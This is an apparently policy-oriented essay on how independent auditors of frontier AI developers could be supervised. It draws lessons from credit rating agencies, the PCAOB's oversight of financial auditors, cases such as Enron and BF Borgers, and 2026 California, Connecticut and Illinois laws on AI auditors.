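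The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer payment using evidence from the 2008 crisis. It concludes that issuer payment gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and points out that even among mortgage-related securities, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But this shows only that the agencies ranked the securities roughly correctly. If 10% of AAA securities and 40% of BBB securities had defaulted, the ranking would be correct, but anyone who bought an AAA security expecting almost no risk would still have been badly misled. An AI safety certificate needs to get the level of risk right, because a buyer who knows only that one developer's model is safer than a rival's doesn't know whether it is safe.

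### Assigned raters and other remedies

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC and called for a study of whether someone other than the issuer should choose the rater. According to the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, the SEC requested comments in May 2011 and reported to Congress on assigned ratings in December 2012. No assignment system followed, and issuers still pay for most ratings.

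An assignment system for ratings would have been harder to run well than Gujarat's. To reward accuracy, an assigner would have to wait years for enough defaults to show which agencies were better. Random assignment avoids that wait but gives good and bad agencies equal work. Nobody can check a forecast the next week the way engineers can check a chimney. The rules would also have to stop issuers from buying a second, more favorable rating and showing investors that instead.

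Another option is to make investors pay again, as some agencies already do. However, Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a small recognised agency whose main customers are investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher returns. Investors who face rating-based rules may want such upgrades, because a generous rating lets them hold a riskier, better-paying bond without setting aside more capital. Similarly, if Northgate's customers paid Harrow's fee but needed an audit certificate only to satisfy their own regulators, Harrow might be no stricter.

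Recognising more agencies has not ended the dominance of the largest three. Their share of all ratings fell from 98.8% at the end of 2007 to 96.5% at the end of 2012, according to Carrier Management, and was still about 95% at the end of 2018. Egan-Jones (2026) cited an SEC report in which S&P had 50% of 2.11 million ratings and Moody's 31.7%, which leaves 18.3% for Fitch and all the others. Competition is stronger in some parts of the market. Kroll, a newer agency, led in ratings of mortgage-backed securities in 2025, according to *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* (Bancroft, 2026).

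Rules that protect independence can make it harder for small agencies to grow. The SEC bars an agency from issuing a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous financial year. An agency with $30 million in revenue reaches that limit with a $3 million client, while one with $3 billion can accept almost $300 million from a single client. In March 2026, the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones after one client requested an unusually large number of ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

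In August the SEC also declined to recognise Egan-Jones's ratings of government bonds and asset-backed securities, because its application contained inaccurate information (Corso (2026), in *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*). That is a sensible reason, but each refusal leaves the large agencies with one fewer competitor.

### When more auditors help

Competition helps when buyers reward accuracy, but it can hurt when clients can shop for a favourable verdict. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with the analysts who forecast companies' share performance. Other researchers have found that competition among these analysts has positive effects. The investment funds that use the forecasts pay for them indirectly and can soon see who was right.

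Becker and Milbourn also cite a study that found an exception to the rule. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began to compete with the established agency, A.M. Best. In Chile, by contrast, a monopoly's first competitor did the most damage. One possible reason for the difference is that insurers' customers care whether their insurer can pay a claim, whereas a polluting car mostly harms people other than its owner.

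AI audits could resemble either kind of market. A hospital that buys diagnostic software has reason to prefer accurate auditors because it will suffer if an audit is wrong. The possible victims of a biological weapon aren't Northgate's customers and have no say in which auditor it hires. Inspection markets are therefore probably the better guide for the gravest risks, and they suggest caution about letting verifiers compete for developers' business, which the federal FRONTIER Act envisages. Because so few auditors can do the work, even one more competitor could matter.

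Chile's tenders suggest a way to keep some competition without letting the client choose its auditor. A public body could invite auditors to bid for a fixed term auditing Northgate, and judge the bids partly on the quality of each auditor's past work. If Harrow won, Northgate couldn't turn to a more lenient auditor, but there would also be no other auditor to catch Harrow's honest mistakes. The public body would therefore have to pay a second team to repeat some of the work.

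## Financial auditing, its supervisor and its four large firms

Four accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, PwC and KPMG, dominate the auditing of American public companies, much as three agencies dominate credit ratings. The auditors have a stricter supervisor than the rating agencies do. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects their work, publishes findings and can expel a firm from the market. It is often the model for proposals to oversee AI audits, including Brundage and colleagues'. The PCAOB has operated for more than twenty years, and in that time a firm it was inspecting committed a large fraud.

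### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. If Andersen had refused to approve Enron's accounts, it would have risked losing $52 million a year, about twice the audit fee.

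When Enron went bankrupt, accountants still supervised themselves. Large firms reviewed each other's quality controls every three years, and critics noted that none of the largest had ever failed a review. Deloitte's favourable review of Andersen, Enron's auditor, came out within weeks of the bankruptcy. Each firm had a reason to be lenient with a rival that might later review it, as do accreditation bodies that evaluate one another.

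Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed.

Andersen lost its whole business over Enron, a client that provided well under 1% of its worldwide revenue. A firm that weighed that revenue against the value of its whole business would have been strict unless it thought discovery very unlikely. But the Houston partners who handled the Enron account depended on it far more than the firm did. Harrow, the imaginary AI auditor, could have the same problem if the person who signs the report on Northgate earns a bonus for keeping Northgate as a client.

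Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The act banned auditors from selling their audit clients several kinds of service, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's executives to its audit committee, a group of directors who aren't part of its management. The company still pays the auditor, so this is a milder version of the client-pays model. The act also replaced peer review of public company audits with inspection by a new body, the PCAOB, whose five members can include only two accountants.

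### How the PCAOB supervises an auditor

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. Registration gives the PCAOB authority over the firm but doesn't show that anyone has examined the firm's work. The PCAOB also writes the standards that auditors must follow, which the profession used to write itself. The SEC, the US securities regulator, must approve them.

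Inspectors visit a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it is smaller. In 2025, they examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms (Jha, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, 2026). In 2024, they inspected 171 firms and more than 800 audits (PCAOB, *Staff Update 2024 Inspection Activities*, 2025).

PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) shows how inspectors choose audits. They reviewed 64 KPMG audits, choosing 48 for their risk and 12 at random. A specialist team chose the other four to look at particular topics, such as work KPMG sent to offshore service centres. The inspectors read only part of each audit's file, usually the parts they considered hardest or most important.

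The PCAOB has to keep secret which audits it will inspect, because a firm that knew could revise the audit files beforehand. KPMG did this between 2015 and 2017, after hiring people from the PCAOB and obtaining confidential lists of planned inspections. The SEC fined it $50 million in 2019. An AI supervisor that recruited from the same small pool of people as the auditors it oversees would face the same risk.

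The most serious finding about an individual audit is a "Part I.A deficiency", named after the part of the report where it appears. It means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. Suppose a retailer values its inventory at $80 million and the auditor accepts the figure without testing how the retailer calculated it. The audit is deficient even if the inventory is worth $80 million. METR made the same distinction when it accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions about risk but rejected the argument for it.

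The firm then receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it. The PCAOB's board can change the findings, and the firm can ask the SEC to review the board's decision. The published version names the audit firm but not its clients.

Criticism of a firm's quality controls stays secret unless the firm fails to deal with it within 12 months. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published such criticism from two earlier reports. The delay gives firms a strong reason to fix their faults, but in the meantime companies choose an auditor without knowing about those faults.

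The PCAOB can punish violations by fining firms, barring individual accountants or revoking a firm's registration. It must keep these cases confidential until it reaches a settlement or final decision. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, has complained that firms "slow roll" cases for this reason, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026).

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies, brokers and dealers. The SEC (2026) approved a levy of $306.0 million for 2026, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million. An audit firm therefore can't respond to a harsh inspection by cutting the inspectors' income, the way a client can stop paying a harsh auditor.

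This kind of supervision is expensive. The PCAOB's 2025 budget was about $400 million, or roughly $510,000 for each public company audit it examined, although the money also paid for standards, enforcement and inspections of brokers' auditors. The per-audit figure is within Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a whole AAL-1 audit, their lowest grade of AI audit.

### Why a deficient audit isn't a wrong set of accounts

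The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency fell sharply in 2025, as Jha's figures show.

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four's US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 public clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
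| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

Auditors of brokerage firms did even worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

Inspectors report gaps in the auditor's evidence whether or not the accounts contain an error, so the 23% doesn't measure how many companies published wrong accounts. None of KPMG's eight deficient audits in 2025 turned out to involve an incorrect opinion. Inspectors also deliberately choose audits that are more likely to have problems, which may make a firm's work look worse than it is.

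That doesn't show that all eight companies' accounts were right. PCAOB inspectors see the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to the company's managers or books, so they may find nothing wrong in the file if the company deceived a careful auditor. The engineers in Gujarat measured the chimney again, whereas PCAOB inspectors mostly check the auditor's record of its work.

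An AI supervisor that inspected only Harrow's files would have the same limitation. It could confirm that Harrow had interviewed the right people and repeated the tests it claimed to, but it couldn't discover that Northgate had secretly trained a second model.

Randomly selected audits would give a better estimate of a firm's usual standard, but inspectors review too few of them. All eight of KPMG's deficient audits in 2025 were among the 48 that inspectors had picked for risk, and none of the 12 random ones had Part I.A deficiencies. But even if one in five of KPMG's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would include no deficient audits about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). In 2023, the audits picked for risk did no worse than the rest, with deficiencies in 11 of 43, compared with 4 of the 15 that inspectors had picked at random or for a special topic.

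### Research on whether inspection works

Phillip Lamoreaux's 2016 study, *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. Foreign companies listed in the United States usually have an auditor from their own country, and some governments, including China's, refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Researchers can't simply make the same comparison among auditors in the United States, because every firm there that audits listed companies is subject to inspection.

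The auditors within reach were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also had fewer signs of manipulated profits. These are indirect measures, and countries that exclude foreign inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect audits. The study is still useful because it measures the effect of possible inspection, which matters for a supervisor that can visit only a few audits. (China opened its audit firms to the PCAOB in 2022, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*.)

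More warnings don't necessarily mean better audits, because an auditor that fears inspectors could also issue them to sound clients. It would then catch more faulty companies but also wrongly fail more sound ones. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox tested whether a firm's later opinions changed with the amount of criticism its internal control audits had received. That amount varied between firms and from year to year. The test allowed for lasting differences between firms and for events that affected all firms in the same year.

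After inspectors found more deficiencies, auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' controls, including for clients whose accounts contained errors at the time and who therefore deserved one. Fees also rose, which is consistent with auditors doing more work. Firms didn't receive criticism at random, so another change at the same firms could explain some of these results. But the study is good evidence that inspection helped auditors catch faults and that clients paid for some of the improvement.

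Supervision also changed which auditors stayed in the market. DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, and that those who left tended to be weaker. AI does not have enough auditors to absorb a similar loss.

### BF Borgers, a registered firm that invented audits

BF Borgers, a small firm in Colorado, was registered with the PCAOB, which had inspected it and found serious deficiencies. In May 2024 the SEC accused the firm of failing to follow PCAOB standards in work used in more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. According to the SEC, staff copied the previous year's audit documents, changed the dates and presented them as new work, and the files recorded planning meetings that hadn't happened. BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, without admitting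 or denying the findings, and the SEC permanently barred both from practising before it.

The SEC found that at least 75% of the filings that relied on the firm's work involved such failures. An inspector who examined three of them at random would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing only sound work (0.25³), so evidence of a problem was easy to find. Proving deliberate fraud takes longer, but the firm kept signing audits in the meantime, and its clients would not have known about any disciplinary case the PCAOB had started.

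Clients also had little reason to care about the deficiencies that the PCAOB did publish. A tiny company that needs an audit only to keep its listing may prefer a cheap auditor regardless of its inspection results, and a developer that needs an audit only to limit its liability might do the same. Published criticism won't drive clients away in such a market, so inspection has to lead to prompt suspension.

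The SEC could close BF Borgers at once because other small firms could take over its clients. The clients had to find new auditors and have some accounts audited again, which was expensive but didn't threaten the market as a whole.

### From eight large firms to four

In the 1980s eight large firms audited most big American companies. Two mergers in 1989 created Ernst & Young (now EY) and Deloitte & Touche, leaving six firms, and the merger of Price Waterhouse with Coopers & Lybrand in 1998 left five. Andersen collapsed in 2002, and most of its large clients moved to the remaining four firms.

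The Big Four audit 51% of the companies registered with the SEC, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Aandeel big four op Amerikaanse controlemarkt stabiel* (2026). Deloitte has 926 of these clients, EY 799, PwC 744 and KPMG 639. More than 200 other firms audit the rest, which are mostly small companies. Measured by the value of listed companies, the Big Four's share is about 80%.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, studied the effects of the mergers in 2003 and 2008 and found no clear evidence that they had raised prices. Fees had risen since 2002, but the Sarbanes–Oxley Act had given auditors more to do. Limited choice was a greater concern. In the 2008 study, 82% of large companies thought they had at most three auditors to choose from, and about 60% considered competition insufficient. The GAO still saw no need for immediate action, partly because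 none of the remedies it considered was clearly effective.

Independence rules can leave a company with fewer than four choices. Suppose a bank uses KPMG as its auditor, Deloitte to design its accounting systems and PwC to run its internal audits. If it wants to replace KPMG, only EY is free to start at once. If EY already audits the bank's main rival, the bank may not want to hire it.

In *Competition in the Audit Market* (2015), Joseph Gerakos and Chad Syverson estimated the cost of losing another large audit firm. They used companies' choices of auditor and the fees they paid to estimate how much each company valued each of the four firms. They then calculated that if one firm left the market, its clients would lose the equivalent of $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year by having to use their next choice. They estimated separately that weaker competition could raise audit fees by a further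 $0.75 billion to $1.3 billion a year. Neither figure includes harm to investors from worse audits or the disruption of moving hundreds of clients at once.

The disruption could be severe. If KPMG closed and the other three firms shared its 639 clients equally, each would gain 213, an increase of about a quarter. Consulting work would bar some of them from auditing particular clients. Many of KPMG's staff would presumably change employers too, which would help, but probably not before the next accounts were due.

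### How a supervisor punishes a firm it can't replace

A supervisor's threat to close an auditor is credible only if the supervisor can bear the consequences. If being strict would cost Harrow an expected $1 million, and being caught giving a false pass would cost it $20 million through closure, leniency stops paying once the chance of being caught exceeds 5%. If Harrow expects only a $2 million fine, that chance has to exceed 50%. A supervisor that can't close an auditor because the market needs it must therefore be much better at detecting false passes to achieve the same deterrence.

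American prosecutors faced this problem in 2005, when KPMG admitted helping rich clients evade tax with fraudulent shelters. They let the firm avoid trial in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three large firms, after the indictment of Andersen had left four. The agreement also spared thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong, so fear of concentration was probably not the only reason.

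In 2023 Germany's audit regulator imposed a penalty harsher than a fine but short of closure. It barred EY's German firm from accepting new listed clients and other public-interest clients for two years because of its audits of Wirecard, a payments company that had reported €1.9 billion that probably never existed. EY could keep its existing clients, so they didn't all need a new auditor at once. A supervisor can also bar the individuals responsible and leave the firm open.

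Frontier AI auditing would have this problem from the start, because perhaps three organisations can do the most difficult audits. A ban on new clients would do little to deter an auditor with only a dozen possible clients. Barring the lead auditor would deter more, but that person might be one of the few who can do the job. A supervisor could prepare by requiring auditors to keep records that a successor could use, and by having a second organisation learn enough about each developer to take over.

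### Rotation, consulting bans and joint audits

Some reforms try to make auditors stricter without changing who pays. The most disputed is mandatory rotation, under which a company must change its audit firm after a fixed period. Rotation reduces *V*, the value of the client's future business, because the auditor will lose the client anyway. It also raises *d*, the chance of discovery, because a successor will examine the same company afresh.

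The case against rotation is that a new auditor doesn't know the company. A GAO study in 2003 found that most large audit firms expected the first year of an audit to cost over 20% more. The firms had an interest in opposing rotation, but independent evidence from Italy, which has required it since the 1970s, supports part of their argument. Mara Cameran and colleagues found in 2015 that new auditors there worked longer hours, and that their clients' reported earnings were of lower quality in the first few years after a change. Gerakos and Syverson estimated that compulsory rotation every ten years would cost American companies about $2.7 billion a year, but didn't estimate how many errors it would prevent.

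The European Union has required audit firms to rotate since 2016, normally after ten years, although countries can allow twenty if the company puts the audit out to tender. American law requires only the lead partner to change, every five years. When the PCAOB considered requiring firms to rotate too in 2011, the industry resisted, and in 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid it. The bill didn't become law, but the PCAOB dropped the idea.

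With only three AI auditors to rotate among, Harrow and Northgate would both know that Harrow would soon return as auditor. Harrow would therefore have a reason to keep Northgate happy even in its last year before rotation. Rotating staff within each auditor would preserve some knowledge of the company, but it wouldn't reduce the auditor's interest in the fee.

The argument for banning auditors from consulting for their clients is stronger than the evidence. Without its $27 million of non-audit work for Enron, Andersen would have had half as much to lose. But researchers disagree about whether such fees generally make auditors lenient. Richard Frankel and colleagues found in 2002 that companies which bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditor showed more signs of manipulated earnings. Mark DeFond and colleagues found in the same year that these fees did not make auditors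 less willing to warn that a client might fail. William Kinney and colleagues found in 2004 that companies which bought tax advice from their auditor had to correct their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful from the tax work.

Companies choose how much consulting to buy, so none of these studies isolates the effect of consulting. Since a lost consulting contract rarely leaves evidence, a ban seems a reasonable precaution where the client can find the service elsewhere. Monitoring software is easy to find elsewhere. A rare skill such as designing tests for biological risk would be harder to find, and the only people able to advise Northgate might be the ones who should audit it.

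In a joint audit, two firms divide the work and sign one opinion. France requires this of companies that publish group accounts, which has helped smaller firms win large clients. A company that wants a lenient opinion has to persuade two auditors, and if one firm collapses, the other already knows the business. But each may rely on the other to do the difficult parts. Denmark dropped its requirement in 2005, and Cédric Lesage and colleagues (2017) found that joint audits there had cost more without measurably better results.

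The argument for joint audits is stronger in AI than in financial auditing, because accounting firms and evaluation firms each have skills the other lacks. The two firms would also learn from each other, which might add a competent auditor to the market within a few years. They would need to agree who was responsible for findings that depended on both firms' work, such as whether Northgate had tested the right model.

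### The PCAOB's dependence on the SEC

The levy protects the PCAOB's independence from auditors but not from the government. The SEC appoints the board's members, approves its budget, levy and standards, and can overturn its sanctions. Congress originally allowed the SEC to remove members only for serious misconduct or failure, but the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will.

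In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC has since replaced all but one member of the board (George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, 2026). The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million, the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%. The PCAOB has approved a further cut to $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). That would be about 12% less than its 2025 budget.

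The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argued that the levy "functions as a tax" and that audit supervision shouldn't burden companies excessively. His argument has some merit, since a body with a guaranteed income has little reason to economise and the companies that pay for the PCAOB can't take their money elsewhere. But the PCAOB's high salaries also made it easy to attack. Brundage and colleagues want a supervisor of AI auditors that can pay more than the civil service, and a government that disliked its findings could likewise attack its pay first.

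The PCAOB's enforcement fell faster than its budget in 2025. It brought 37 disciplinary actions, down from 51 the year before, and its fines halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Most of the actions came before July, when the chair, Erica Williams, was forced out. Cornerstone Research counted 28 cases about auditing itself under Williams that year and five under her temporary successor, a fall from about four a month to one. Williams may have hurried to finish cases before leaving, which would exaggerate the difference.

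The SEC may be taking over some of this work. In March 2026 it began hiring for a new group to investigate auditors. It can act publicly and take an auditor to court, which the PCAOB can't do, so the change could make punishment quicker. However, the SEC brought only two actions against auditors in 2025 (The Brattle Group, *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover*, 2026) and has lost 18% of its staff (Mondaq, *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*). The PCAOB keeps its disciplinary powers, and in September a federal court ruled in its favour in a case that two anonymous auditors had brought over its proceedings (Plotnick, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*, 2026).

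Inspections are changing too. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants them to focus less on individual files and more on firms' quality control systems (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). He also wants inspectors to use firms' own assessments to find risky audits, which he thinks could let them inspect more audits (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). Examining the whole system can reveal why a firm keeps making the same mistake. But BF Borgers had falsified the records of its own supervision, so an inspector would have needed to read its audit files closely to see that the work was copied.

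In June the PCAOB also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the PCAOB planned to close its office for investors' interests. Investors rely on audits but don't choose the auditor, so they have few other ways to object if supervision becomes lax.

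### Better audits or softer inspections

These changes make it hard to interpret the fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate from 20% to 8%. Kramer finds the fall implausible. He calculates that earlier trends would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and that a fall to 8% by chance would be extremely unlikely. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%. The PCAOB gave all four firms' reports the same date in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last.

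Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after firms complained, though he admits that this is speculation. He also notes that Logothetis and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work for EY, and that neither body has said whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm. The PCAOB's confidentiality rules would prevent it from publishing the draft findings that could confirm or refute his suspicion.

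There is evidence on the other side. In September 2025, about five months before Logothetis took office, the PCAOB's acting chair reported that early results showed fewer serious faults at the large firms (Bloomberg Government's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025)). EY attributes its improvement to new technology and changes in how it works, according to CFO Dive. Inspectors picked as many KPMG audits for risk, and as many at random, as they had in 2024, so a change in that mix can't explain KPMG's improvement. The fault rate also fell at most smaller firms, which have much less political influence than the Big Four.

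The early results make it unlikely that the new board invented the whole improvement, but they don't show how large the improvement was before the firms saw their drafts. The fall in smaller firms' rates doesn't show this either, because those rates would also have fallen if inspections had become softer for all firms.

An AI supervisor could avoid some of this doubt by publishing how many draft findings it removed and why, without naming the developer. It could also report the results of randomly chosen inspections separately and let an outside body repeat a few of those inspections. These figures would be most useful after a change of leadership, when outsiders have the most reason to wonder whether the auditors or the inspectors have changed.

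## State laws in California, Connecticut and Illinois

California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws about AI auditors in 2026. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire auditors. California will register auditors and designate some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but it won't require anyone to hire one. Connecticut will try out a few verifiers for three years. None of the three states created a supervisor with powers and funding comparable to those of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which can inspect any firm that audits companies listed in the United States and pays its inspectors from a levy.

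### How SB 813 changed before it became law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The legislature had dropped a proposed commission on AI safety standards before it passed the bill, but some accounts of the law describe earlier drafts. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, for example, reports that the law creates the commission.

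According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 version of the California bill would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. By June 2026, the bill would instead have created a seven-member commission to write one set of standards for legal compliance and a stricter set for independent verification organizations (IVOs) to apply.

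GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, must publish criteria for designating IVOs and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law sets no date for the first designation, and it contains no certification scheme, presumption or commission.

### What an IVO has to show

An applicant to become an independent verification organization (IVO) must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. It must also supply documents that let the agency check its claims.

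The agency writes the detailed criteria, but it must at least consider whether Harrow can assess the risks of an AI system and has people with "sufficient technical expertise". This suits frontier auditing better than ISO/IEC 42006, under which few biologists would qualify as auditors. However, the agency has to decide what is sufficient, and it will need its own experts to recognise a weak biology team. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know the subject, but they will work for the IVOs' clients.

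The agency must also consider Harrow's independence. Harrow should not depend on Northgate for its operations or management, and Northgate should have no control over Harrow's conclusions. The law doesn't limit how much of Harrow's income can come from one client or forbid Harrow from selling Northgate other services. The agency could add such rules, because it must also consider how an IVO manages conflicts of interest.

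The law lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but not on terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the result. Northgate could therefore pay Harrow a flat $500,000, but not $400,000 plus a $100,000 bonus for a favourable report. The market-rate limit should also stop Northgate from paying $5 million for the same work, although a market rate is hard to establish when the market has only a dozen clients.

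The rule leaves the larger incentive in place, because Northgate still chooses its IVO and can hire another one next year. Gujarat's scheme also fixed the auditor's fee, but it didn't let plants choose their auditors.

### Supervision of IVOs and the weight of an audit in court

The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must cover conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, failure to follow appropriate standards, and false statements in applications or audit reports. They must also cover any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. These grounds are broad enough for the agency to remove almost any bad IVO if it learns of the misconduct.

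The agency's regular source of information is an annual report from each IVO, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and lists changes to its application, its governance and any funding that bears on its independence. It doesn't have to include how many clients the IVO assessed, how many it criticised or which engagements ended early. The IVO can also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes and justifies the redactions. An agency that relied on these reports could learn that an IVO had a new investor, but not that the IVO had passed a dangerous model. The law doesn't provide for inspections or back-checks, or for a fee or appropriation to fund them.

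SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The main legal reason to do so is that in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Northgate could use an audit to argue that it had been careful, but a jury could still disagree. This is much weaker than the presumption in the 2025 bill.

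The provision refers to the standard the auditor followed and doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO. If a court reads it literally, Northgate could get the same benefit from an undesignated auditor that used the right standard. Designation would then matter mostly for an auditor's reputation, unless a later law required developers to use IVOs.

### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, applies to more auditors but requires less of them. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering.

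A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an audit of Northgate's controls for following its framework would presumably count. A test of whether Northgate's model can help someone make a biological weapon probably wouldn't count unless it was part of a compliance audit. Some of the evaluators whose work matters most for catastrophic risk may therefore not have to register.

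It is also unclear whether those evaluators can become IVOs. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But it also lets an organisation register as an IVO without conducting compliance audits. The agency will have to decide whether an organisation that only tests models can apply.

Registration involves no examination. Harrow must list any accreditations it holds, but it doesn't need any to register. It must also name the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about its accuracy. Its audit teams must collectively have the skills for the job, but nobody checks this in advance.

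The duties that apply after registration are more useful. Harrow's report must disclose anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in its access to evidence, systems or information. Harrow must also keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years, so the audit could be checked later. But it only has to give the report to Northgate, which can keep an unfavorable report private, as employers in New York City can.

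### From employment bans to narrower duties

The April 2025 draft of AB 1405 had two 12-month bans on moving between auditors and their clients (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). The enacted law weakened both bans.

| Period | April 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 months before the audit | Nobody who had worked for the client could audit it | The ban covers only people whose job gave them a material role in what the audit examines |
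| During the audit | No separate rule | Auditors may not seek, discuss or accept a job with the client |
| The 12 months after the audit | Auditors could not take a job with the client | No ban |

The narrower rule on past employment seems sensible. An engineer who spent last year on Northgate's billing software has little reason to protect its biology team, and frontier auditing has too few engineers to exclude many of them. Under the narrower rule, someone who helped write the biology test still has to wait a year.

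Removing the one-year ban on auditors joining a developer they have audited is harder to justify. Without it, Harrow's lead auditor could sign a favourable report on Friday and apply to Northgate on Monday. If Northgate paid $300,000 a year more than Harrow, raising her chance of a job there by 10 percentage points would be worth $30,000 in the first year alone. Under the draft, she would have had to wait a year, by which time Northgate might have forgotten the favour or filled the vacancy. But a ban could discourage people from becoming auditors, because with only a dozen frontier developers, each audit would close off a large part of the job market.

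The enacted law also added a ban on self-review. If Harrow sold Northgate software to monitor its AI agents, Harrow could not then assess that software in an audit. It could still audit other parts of Northgate, as long as the sale would not reasonably be expected to impair Harrow's independence.

### Complaints, accountants and fees

Anyone can report a violation by a registered auditor through the agency's website, and the agency can then investigate. Relying on complaints worked badly in New York City. Outsiders won't see most audit reports in California, and Northgate has no reason to complain about leniency, so complaints are most likely to come from Harrow's own employees. The law therefore forbids Harrow to stop employees from reporting violations or to retaliate against those who do.

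If the agency confirms a violation, it can remove Harrow from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give Harrow written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. AB 1405 sets no fine. It also doesn't specify a penalty for auditing without registration, and the agency can investigate only registered auditors, although the Attorney General may be able to use other laws.

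Accountants still have to register under AB 1405, but those with a California licence satisfy its rules on reports, independence and competence by following their profession's own standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board has experience disciplining auditors, but it may be less able to judge whether an auditor understood a frontier model.

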